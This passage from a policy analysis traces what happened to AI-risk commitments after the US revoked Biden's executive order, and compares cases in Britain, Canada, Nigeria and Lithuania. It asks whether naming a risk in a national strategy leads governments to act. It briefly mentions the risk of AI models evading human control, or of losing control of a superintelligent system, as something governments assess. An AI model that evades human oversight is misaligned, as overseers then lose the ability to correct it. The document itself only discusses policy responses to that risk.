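Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instructions but doesn't automatically undo what agencies have done under them. Three days after the revocation, Trump issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of American "global AI dominance". It gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and presidential advisers 180 days to write what became the AI Action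 Plan.

Revoking the order did most damage to monitoring and review, the parts of risk management that depend on repetition. People can still read the reports that agencies finished, but agencies no longer have to write new ones. The first assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure were due on 28 January 2024, and the second set was due about a week after the revocation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers, but it had not made the rule final when the order was revoked.

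| Outcome | Commitment | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Compulsory reports from developers of the largest models | The instruction ended with the order; a June 2026 order set up voluntary access instead |
| Stopped | Yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure | The order's requirement ended after one round |
| Continued on new terms | Risk rules for agencies' own AI | New memos replaced the old ones in April 2025 |
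| Continued on new terms | Chief AI officers | The new memos kept the role |
| Continued on new terms | Testing centre at NIST | It kept testing under new names and priorities |
| Protected by statute | NIST's AI risk framework | The duty to maintain it remained, but the White House sought changes to its content |
| Protected by statute | Inventories of agencies' AI uses | Agencies still had to prepare them every year |

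The rules for agencies' own AI proved fairly durable. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, report that the replacement memos still require agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. By April 2026 agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them (12%) as high-impact. Another memo in December 2025 added requirements for "unbiased" language models. Although the rules survived, Felt and Pan found that agencies were applying the guidance unevenly.

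The statutory protections mostly came from laws older than Biden's order. Congress had required NIST's risk framework in 2020, so the new administration could not simply abolish that duty. It could still change what the framework covered, because a legal duty to maintain a risk document does not guarantee that a particular societal risk will stay in it. The AI Action Plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces in part, calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change.

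Two executive orders also lasted without having the force of a statute. Trump signed them in 2019 and 2020, and Biden left them in place. In 2025, GAO listed both among the current sources of AI requirements. An executive order can therefore survive a change of party if the next president does not strongly object to it.

### The American testing centre's names and work

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second renaming followed Trump's decision to have the government call AI "Super Intelligence", which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported in September.

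Some of this was only a change of label. NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists research, testing, guidelines and standards as the agency's work.

A consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advises NIST dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026. Its stated focus also changed to innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). However, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists "risks and impacts" and chemical and biological security among the consortium's six working groups. NIST had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings or achievements, so outsiders have little to compare the new work with.

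The centre kept testing models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier partnerships that officials had renegotiated to fit the new policy.

The AI Action Plan also gave CAISI the task of checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In March 2026, CAISI began developing ways for federal agencies to evaluate the AI tools they use (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). Because CAISI has so few resources, these tasks could take time away from its work on severe risks, even if no safety tests are cancelled.

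The clearest losses came more than a year after the change of government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days in the job. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's replacement left within months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

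In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politicians might soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

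The centre was still publishing some material. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. Such guidance can improve future tests, but the public cannot learn from it what the centre found when it tested a particular model.

Funding changed much less than leadership. ABC News puts the centre's 2026 budget at $10 million, the same as the limit Congress set for 2024 and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, and the British institute's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million, so the sources disagree mainly about whether to count the loan.

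### Where American policy stood in December 2026

By then the Trump administration had returned to some of the concerns in the order it had revoked. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. In September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but ABC News reported that the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

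In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. Clayton is senior enough to settle disputes between agencies, but CNA describes his task as coordinating efforts to maintain American leadership in AI, which does not clearly make anyone responsible for the risk of losing control of AI.

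Some members of Congress wanted to require more of developers than Biden's order had. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

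The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It also reports that the new majority had not decided how Congress would handle AI. Trump would still control executive orders, so the election made new legislation more likely but restored none of the duties that ended in 2025.

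### Britain and Canada

A Conservative government created Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025, Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

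The new focus was a real change for people concerned about discrimination, because the best-funded public testing body would no longer prioritize it. Work on severe risks continued with a large staff and budget. The institute also kept its research on loss of control, although the removal of the word "safety" could have suggested a retreat from that subject.

Canada shows the opposite pattern. In June 2022 the Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required those responsible for high-impact AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm, with penalties for breaches. It lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign and Parliament's session ended.

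The Liberals stayed in power under Mark Carney, whose government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. Solomon said in 2025 that the government would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI, and that it did not plan to revive the old act as a whole. Ministers began work on a new national strategy instead. The 2023 voluntary code for companies remained, as did the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

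Canada therefore kept the word "safety", an institute and a research budget, but lost a proposed legal duty to reduce risks. This was strictly a failure of delivery, because the act never came into force. It also shows that a commitment can lapse without a change of party, when a parliamentary session ends and the next prime minister has other priorities.

### What makes a commitment last

A statute is harder to remove than an executive order because the legislature has to repeal it. But a statute does less to ensure that agencies carry out a duty well or that its content stays the same. American agencies missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, and the White House could seek to rewrite NIST's risk framework without asking Congress to repeal anything. A more protective law would specify which risks officials must cover and require them to publish the results.

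The American testing centre lacks even basic protection of this kind. Transformer reports that no statute sets out its responsibilities, and that neither the government nor developers have a legal duty to act on its findings. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law. According to Transformer, the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The law would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still ignore its advice.

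A dedicated budget helps pay staff while priorities change. The American centre's $10 million probably helped it continue testing after Trump revoked the order, but the amount was too small to make it influential. Annual funding also has to be renewed. Canada's five-year allocation is more secure, though a later government can cut that too.

Expert staff preserve knowledge that would take years to rebuild. Transformer credits the American centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, which helps explain how testing continued through several changes of leadership. Staff alone cannot protect a commitment, because ministers can move them, replace their director or stop them from publishing. They may also leave for companies that pay more.

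International obligations vary in strength. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy in 2024, but a treaty binds a country only once the country ratifies it, and the United States had not done so when Trump took office. The EU's AI Act is much stronger, because a newly elected government in one member state cannot repeal it. The member states and the European Parliament can still amend it together, as they did when they postponed its rules on high-risk uses.

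In these cases, commitments lasted most reliably when they had support across parties. That support helps explain why Trump's early AI orders survived under Biden and why the British institute survived under Labour. But parties agree more easily on research and inventories than on rules that could delay a profitable product, so the most durable commitments may be the ones that require the least. The bipartisan bill on compulsory reviews is a harder test of this support, because companies could lose money if it passed.

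### The case for letting governments change course

An elected government should be free to drop its predecessor's priorities. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in The National, promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so Trump had told voters what would happen. Biden had also issued the order without a vote in Congress, and a president who makes policy that way has little ground to complain when a successor reverses it the same way.

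A change of policy can also correct a mistake. The AI Action Plan argues that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and that AI is too important to smother in bureaucracy at an early stage. Even supporters of the order could see that its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, like South Korea's, would go out of date. Biden anticipated this and told the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. If Congress had instead fixed the number in law, the rule would have been more durable but worse, because the number would have been harder to update.

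These are good arguments for letting a government change how it treats a risk. They are a weaker defence of what happened in January 2025, because Trump cancelled the duties three days before he ordered the review. He did not explain in either order what harm the safety reports had done, or why the government no longer needed them to learn whether a model could evade human control.

A new government could change priorities without leaving such gaps by publishing, for each serious risk its predecessor was managing, whether it accepts that the risk exists, who is now responsible for it and what will replace any duty it cancels. Britain came fairly close in 2025, when ministers announced which subjects the institute would and would not concentrate on, though they did not name a successor for its work on bias. The Trump administration published a new plan within six months, but in that time no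 federal instruction replaced the one that had required safety reports from developers of the most powerful models.

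## Whether naming a risk causes governments to act

Britain named the long-term risk of misaligned AI in 2021 and set up a public body to study it in 2023. The strategy may have led to the body, but ministers might have created it anyway. The case for a causal link has three premises:

1. When a government names a risk in its AI strategy, the risk joins the agenda, the short list of problems that ministers and senior officials are working on.
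2. A place on the agenda brings staff and money.
3. The staff and money produce risk management.

The argument holds only if all three steps happen. If each step followed from the one before it 60% of the time, naming a risk would lead to risk management in only about 22% of cases (0.6³). The 60% figure is invented, but the calculation shows that three steps can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all happen.

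### From the strategy to the agenda

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Europe. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) analyses 22 strategies from 21 countries, 1,068 pages in all, published between September 2017 and February 2020. One of the researchers also took part in three committees drafting strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts who had helped write or publicise such strategies.

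The researchers conclude that people widely use national AI strategies as public reference points in debates about responsible AI. Drafters wrote for companies, campaigners and the general public as well as ministries, and governments turned the texts into videos and media briefings. One adviser said the aim was to create "something like a political mandate for action". An official who later wants money to assess a risk can point out that the government has already accepted the need.

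But a mandate can be for something other than reducing risk. Bucher and colleagues found that the strategies combine fear and hope to create urgency, and that the fear was sometimes of losing a race. Belgium's strategy, for example, puts investment on the agenda by warning that other countries are already investing and that Belgium might fall behind.

There is also little evidence about effects. Three interviews can show what some drafters hoped for, but Bucher and colleagues state that they do not trace how the texts changed anyone's behaviour. A text can evidently circulate as a country's strategy without giving any official a mandate. Lithuania's government never approved its 2019 document, yet Bucher and colleagues do not include Lithuania among the nine countries that had no published strategy when they collected their data.

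A government may act on a risk named in its strategy without the strategy having caused the action. Somebody in government has to care about a risk before it gets into a strategy, and the same person may later push for action. To show that the text itself had an effect, researchers would need to find people who acted because of it and had not been interested in the risk before.

### From the agenda to money, and from money to results

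Britain offers some support for the second premise. The government agreed in January 2025 to expand its testing institute, and a year later it reported £240 million for the purpose. But it was acting on a specific recommendation with a named body to receive the money, which is much more than a named risk. Fewer than half of the 12 countries in EUROSAI's parallel audit reported a clearly defined AI budget.

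Latvia shows how a legal duty can lead officials to estimate the cost of meeting it. It has no AI strategy, and its state auditors found AI goals scattered across various documents. Yet its government estimated that carrying out the EU's AI Act would cost about €1 million a year, according to the Latvian review that EUROSAI published with the audit. Officials could make that estimate because the Act specifies functions and tasks, which a general statement about taking societal risks seriously does not.

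The Latvian auditors' survey also modestly supports the third premise. Of the public institutions that used AI or planned to, 23 (62%) had assessed the risk of bias and other ethical problems or were planning to do so. That figure includes institutions that were only planning an assessment, so the share that had completed one could be much lower.

Lithuania's auditors found worse results when they questioned 22 public bodies that were running AI projects and therefore had at least some staff and money for AI. Eighteen (82%) did not identify or assess the risks of their systems. None had carried out an impact assessment or had a plan to reduce the risks. The bodies said that the risks mattered but that they had no method for managing them. Funding for AI does not lead to risk management unless someone sets aside part of it for that purpose and knows how to do the work.

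### Four rival explanations

Governments may act on AI risks for reasons that have little to do with their strategies. Each explanation leads to different expectations about when governments will act and who will take part.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The strategy named the risk | Plans, bids for money or new staff soon after publication, with officials citing the text |
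| A technical shock | Many countries act at about the same time, whatever their strategies contain |
| A leader's personal interest | Action starts or stops when the leader changes, and the new body answers to that leader |
| Pressure from experts or companies | Meetings and public appeals come shortly before decisions, and ministers repeat the arguments |
| Law made above the national level | Countries under the same law pass similar measures, including countries without a strategy |

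There is strong evidence that a technical shock prompted governments to act. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, cite Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, which records 257 regulatory developments on AI worldwide between January 2020 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 3,305 from then until July 2026. The monthly average rose from about 7 to about 75. The number of countries with an AI strategy grew by only about 40% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

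The comparison somewhat exaggerates ChatGPT's effect. One law can count as several developments as it moves through a parliament, and the EU had already proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Many of the measures are also non-binding or still under discussion. Even so, a tenfold increase is hard to attribute to strategies that most of these governments had written years earlier.

An adviser told Bucher and colleagues that one country's president had imposed the rhetoric in its strategy. A president with that much influence over the text could probably also decide which parts officials carried out.

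Pressure from companies can hinder government action on a risk as well as encourage it. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Khanal and colleagues that large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize, and suggest that this helps explain why African governments pay more attention to adopting AI than to making it safe. If so, a government could name a risk in its strategy and still prioritize the projects that companies were offering over addressing it.

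These explanations can combine. A new AI model may alarm experts, who persuade a prime minister to act, and officials may then cite an older strategy to justify the decision. In that case, the strategy would have made the action easier but not caused it.

### Where the British taskforce came from

The British government reported no progress on its two promises about long-term and catastrophic risk in July 2022, ten months after it made them. Rishi Sunak became prime minister that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The events that led to the institute then followed within a year:

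- 13 March 2023: in an update of its security and foreign policy, the government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT.
- 22 March: an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- 24 April: the government gives the taskforce an initial £100 million.
- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
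- 30 May: hundreds of AI researchers and executives sign a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.
- 18 June: the government appoints Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce.
- 26 October: Sunak announces that the taskforce's work will continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute.

In April, ministers described the taskforce's job mainly as building Britain's own capability in foundation models and helping public services adopt safe ones. They modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. It did not begin as a safety body, and its original purpose fits the economic aims of the 2021 strategy much better than the strategy's passage on misaligned AI.

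The emphasis then moved towards severe risks in about two months. According to the official account, Sunak's meeting with the three companies covered existential threats, among other subjects. Ministers put Hogarth in charge, a prominent critic of the race towards what he called "God-like" AI, who had called for slowing it in a Financial Times essay in April.

Sunak's October speech is the clearest ministerial statement of why the institute was needed. Sunak described losing control of a superintelligent system as an unlikely but extreme risk and quoted the experts' statement of 30 May, which suggests that expert pressure influenced the decision to create the institute. But a politician may choose quotations to persuade an audience, so a speech is weaker evidence of motives than private papers from the time of the decision.

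According to Hogarth's first progress report, published in September 2023, the department had only one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most capable models) when he took over the taskforce that June. The 2021 strategy had promised to evaluate the government's technical expertise in this field. Whether or not officials did so, the department still had hardly any of that expertise nearly two years later.

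Some official interest did predate the shock of ChatGPT, since the Commons science committee opened its inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In August 2023 the committee warned that the government's approach to regulation, which ministers had set out in a White Paper only five months earlier, risked falling behind the technology.

| Evidence | What it favours |
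|---|---|
| No reported progress on either promise by July 2022 | Events of 2023 |
| Taskforce reported to the prime minister and technology secretary | A leader's interest |
| First purpose was capability and adoption | The strategy's economic aims |
| Almost no frontier researchers in June 2023 | Events of 2023 |
| Sunak quoted the experts' statement | Expert pressure |
| The promised White Paper proposed a central function to assess AI risks | The 2021 strategy |

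The strategy's best claim to have led to action is in the last row. It promised a White Paper on regulation, which came out late, in March 2023, and proposed that a central team assess risks across the economy. The government set up such a team that year, and the team keeps the AI risk register that ministers have described to Parliament. The register can therefore be traced fairly directly to the strategy, though to its promise of a White Paper by a set date rather than to its passage on catastrophic risk.

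The events of early 2023 explain the taskforce and the institute better than Britain's 2021 strategy does. This reading fits what happened in the United States, which had no single national AI strategy. Within days of the British announcement, President Biden issued an order on advanced AI and the Commerce Department announced its own institute. Britain's summit on AI safety, held that same week, probably influenced the American timing, but the 2021 strategy can't explain why the US government was ready to act.

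The most useful evidence would be government documents written before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. A funding bid to test advanced models, a design for an evaluation team or a job advertisement from that period would show that the risk passage in the 2021 strategy had started work that ChatGPT only accelerated. If the earliest such document dates from 2023 and does not mention the strategy, the passage probably had little effect. It may still have helped officials raise the risk in 2023 without sounding eccentric, because the risk was already in an approved document. The published record can't rule this out, but interviews could help test it.

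### What became of Nigeria's risk framework

Nigeria published a draft strategy in August 2024 and the final version in September 2025. Mondaq's *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy* finds that the strategy identifies bias, loss of privacy, security threats, job displacement and misinformation as risks. The OECD's summary of the strategy lists an independent regulator, a group of ethics experts and a National AI Risk Management Framework for economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. Digital Watch's *Nigirian National AI Strategy (NAIS) 2024* (2024) reports that the draft also included timelines, performance indicators and responsible bodies. As written, this is much closer to a working commitment than Britain's 2021 promises were.

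There is little sign that the framework is in use. Buza and Taha found that by July 2026 the ethics group was still only planned. Parliament was considering bills to create an AI commission and a regulatory authority, one of them since October 2024, but had passed no AI law. In *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (allAfrica, 2026, first published by African Arguments), Glory Chidera Madueke notes that the government launched a multilingual assistant for public services in May 2026, before it had finished its AI policies. Madueke treats the risk framework and the regulator as things the country still needs.

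It is also unclear what the National AI Trust, one of the new bodies, does. Buza and Taha write that the government established this group of experts and ministers in February 2025, but Madueke calls it "proposed" and asks who would have the power to demand data about a government system or hear an appeal against it.

Other parts of the Nigerian state have acted. The data protection authority's directive, in effect since September 2025, requires organisations to test AI tools in low-risk settings before using them on personal data and to stop using tools whose risks they can't reduce. The central bank adopted standards in June 2025 that will require yearly independent checks of financial AI models, including for bias, but only from March 2028.

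Until then, bank customers have limited protection. allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026) describes a small trader who could not buy food or restock her business when an AI fraud system froze her account for two to three days. It notes that no rule requires banks to audit such systems against local fraud patterns before using them.

The timing of these measures makes it less likely that the strategy caused them. The data protection directive implements a law from 2023, and the central bank acted three months before the final strategy came out. The 2024 draft might have influenced both, but each regulator already had its own legal powers and reasons to act. A later instruction from the ministry responsible for the AI strategy may even delay another measure. From August 2026, the communications regulator was due to require internet providers to give notice before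 deploying certain AI tools, but in July the ministry told regulators to keep existing rules on internet platforms and similar matters unchanged until it had a single national policy.

Nigeria's strategy has nevertheless improved its international standing. The country rose 42 places to 38th of 135 in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, and the index's report praised the strategy, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index*. Nigeria scored 63 out of 100 for trust and safety but 24 for the use of AI in public services. If an index gives credit for frameworks, a government can improve its standing by announcing one before anybody uses it.

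It is too early to call the strategy a failure. The final version was 14 months old in November 2026. When Britain's strategy was that age, ChatGPT was about to be released and the British government had no taskforce either.

### Lithuania's law without a strategy

Lithuania's government never approved the 2019 strategy, but the country has a law on supervising AI. Parliament passed it on 5 November 2026 by 92 votes to none, with three abstentions, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian parliament adopts law to implement EU AI Act* (2026).

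tv3.lt's *Priimtas dirbtinio intelekto priežiūros įstatymas* reports that the law was due to take effect on 1 December. The economy ministry coordinates, the communications regulator oversees the work of the other supervisors, and a digital agency advises public bodies. In an earlier committee hearing, officials planned for 11 supervising institutions, including the central bank and the transport safety authority (tv3.lt's *RRT* covers the hearing). The law also sets out how to handle complaints and punish breaches.

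Lithuania offers unusually good evidence about cause, because officials told the state auditors what they would have done without the EU's AI Act. To avoid over-regulation, the economy ministry planned to put only the Act's requirements into national law, and to propose more only if a need arose. Without the Act, Lithuania would probably have had no AI supervision of this kind in 2026.

Pressure from domestic auditors may explain part of the result. In May 2025 the auditors found that 19 of the 22 public bodies lacked national guidance on using AI, and they recommended that the ministry write some. The digital agency's new role could help meet that recommendation. But the supervisors and penalties come from the EU's requirements.

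Estonia, by comparison, has an approved AI strategy and the same EU obligations, yet the European Commission has criticised it for delay in setting up supervision. Its minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Pakosta partly blamed the delay on the EU's changes to its own rules and would prefer a central European supervisor. The country without an approved strategy acted sooner, though two countries are too few to show much.

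EU law also limits what Lithuania does. Lithuanian supervisors deal mainly with high-risk uses that could harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that grades students. The EU's AI Office handles loss-of-control risks, so the Lithuanian law does little by itself about long-term risk.

The government has also set economic targets without an AI strategy. In October 2026 it approved a digital strategy for 2026 to 2040, which still needs parliament's consent. The digital strategy aims to raise the share of companies using AI from 21% to 75%, according to ELTA's *Parengta nauja Lietuvos skaitmeninės plėtros strategija*. None of the targets in the ministry's announcement are for reducing AI risks. Officials are also preparing a new AI strategy, which a deputy minister expected to finish by early 2027 (diena.lt, *Ministerija baigia kurti lietuvių kalbos išteklius, skirtus dirbtinio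 intelekto sprendimams*). If the AI strategy names risks that Lithuania's supervisors are already handling, a later researcher who ignored the dates could easily credit it with the supervisors' work.

### Sorting the cases

The cases fall into four groups, according to whether an approved AI strategy named the risk and whether visible action followed.

| | Action followed | Little visible action so far |
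|---|---|---|
| Risk named | Britain: loss of control | Nigeria: the risks its national framework was meant to cover |
| Risk not named in an approved AI strategy | United States in 2023: severe risks from advanced models; Lithuania: high-risk uses of AI | North Macedonia: privacy and ethical risks in government AI |

North Macedonia had no AI strategy and no dedicated AI law when its auditors reported in June 2025. They found that public bodies did not apply data protection standards well enough in AI projects and that the data protection agency lacked the capacity to supervise them. Lithuania's auditors described rather similar weaknesses within weeks. Lithuania is in the EU and had to pass a law, while North Macedonia is only a candidate for membership. This contrast is what one would expect if EU law were the main reason governments acted, though the two countries also differ in wealth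 and administration.

Some governments acted on a risk without naming it (the lower left group), and others named a risk but did not act (the upper right group), so naming is neither necessary nor sufficient for action. It could still make action more likely, just as a smoke alarm makes escape from a fire more likely without being necessary or sufficient.

The number of cases in each group doesn't show how common the patterns are, because the countries were chosen for the evidence they offer, not at random. A country's group also depends on the date. Britain would have belonged with Nigeria in July 2022 but had changed groups by November 2023, although its strategy had not changed. Something besides the text must therefore have made the difference, even if the text helped.

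A better test would record whether each strategy published before ChatGPT named loss of control as a risk. Researchers could then compare what those governments did in 2023 and 2024, controlling for the size of each country's AI industry and whether EU law applied. But few early strategies seem to have discussed loss of control in any detail, so the result could depend on a single country with an unusual prime minister.

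### The longer record of climate adaptation

The British government regularly names the risks of climate change, such as floods and heat, because the law requires it to. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers must assess these risks every five years and then publish a programme for dealing with them. The independent Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on progress every two years, and the government has to reply.

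This arrangement meets several criteria that AI strategies do not. Ministers have deadlines, departments have responsibilities, and outsiders with legal standing check the results. The 2022 assessment covered 61 risks and opportunities.

Delivery has still been poor. In 2023 the committee examined 45 outcomes that a well-prepared country would achieve, such as reliable water supplies, and found fully credible plans for only five. Its latest two-yearly report, published in April 2025, did not rate delivery as good for any outcome and judged that progress was too slow, had stalled or was going in the wrong direction.

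The law has not forced ministers to adopt a stronger programme. Campaigners argued in court that the programme published in 2023 was too weak to meet the Act's requirements, but the High Court rejected their claim in October 2024. A duty to publish objectives and policies can leave ministers wide discretion over how ambitious to make them.

The adaptation case mainly undermines the later premises of the causal argument. The risks have been on the official agenda since 2008, and departments have people working on them, yet the committee keeps finding too little protection. The system does give Parliament a regular, public account of this failure. Nobody knows how much worse preparations would have been without the Act.

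The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Long records of hazards such as river floods help experts describe what a well-prepared country would look like, but no one can yet do this for loss of control of AI. A five-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI, given that Britain's AI policy changed direction within two months in 2023.

Britain can't stop climate change alone, but its government, councils and companies can raise flood walls and shade hospital wards. It has less control over AI risk, because most of the leading AI developers are abroad and British officials can't repair their models. But climate adaptation depends on thousands of separate decisions by builders, farmers, hospitals and water companies, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If a government or a group of governments gained authority over those companies, a few orders could reduce AI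 risk faster than any adaptation programme could reduce climate risk.
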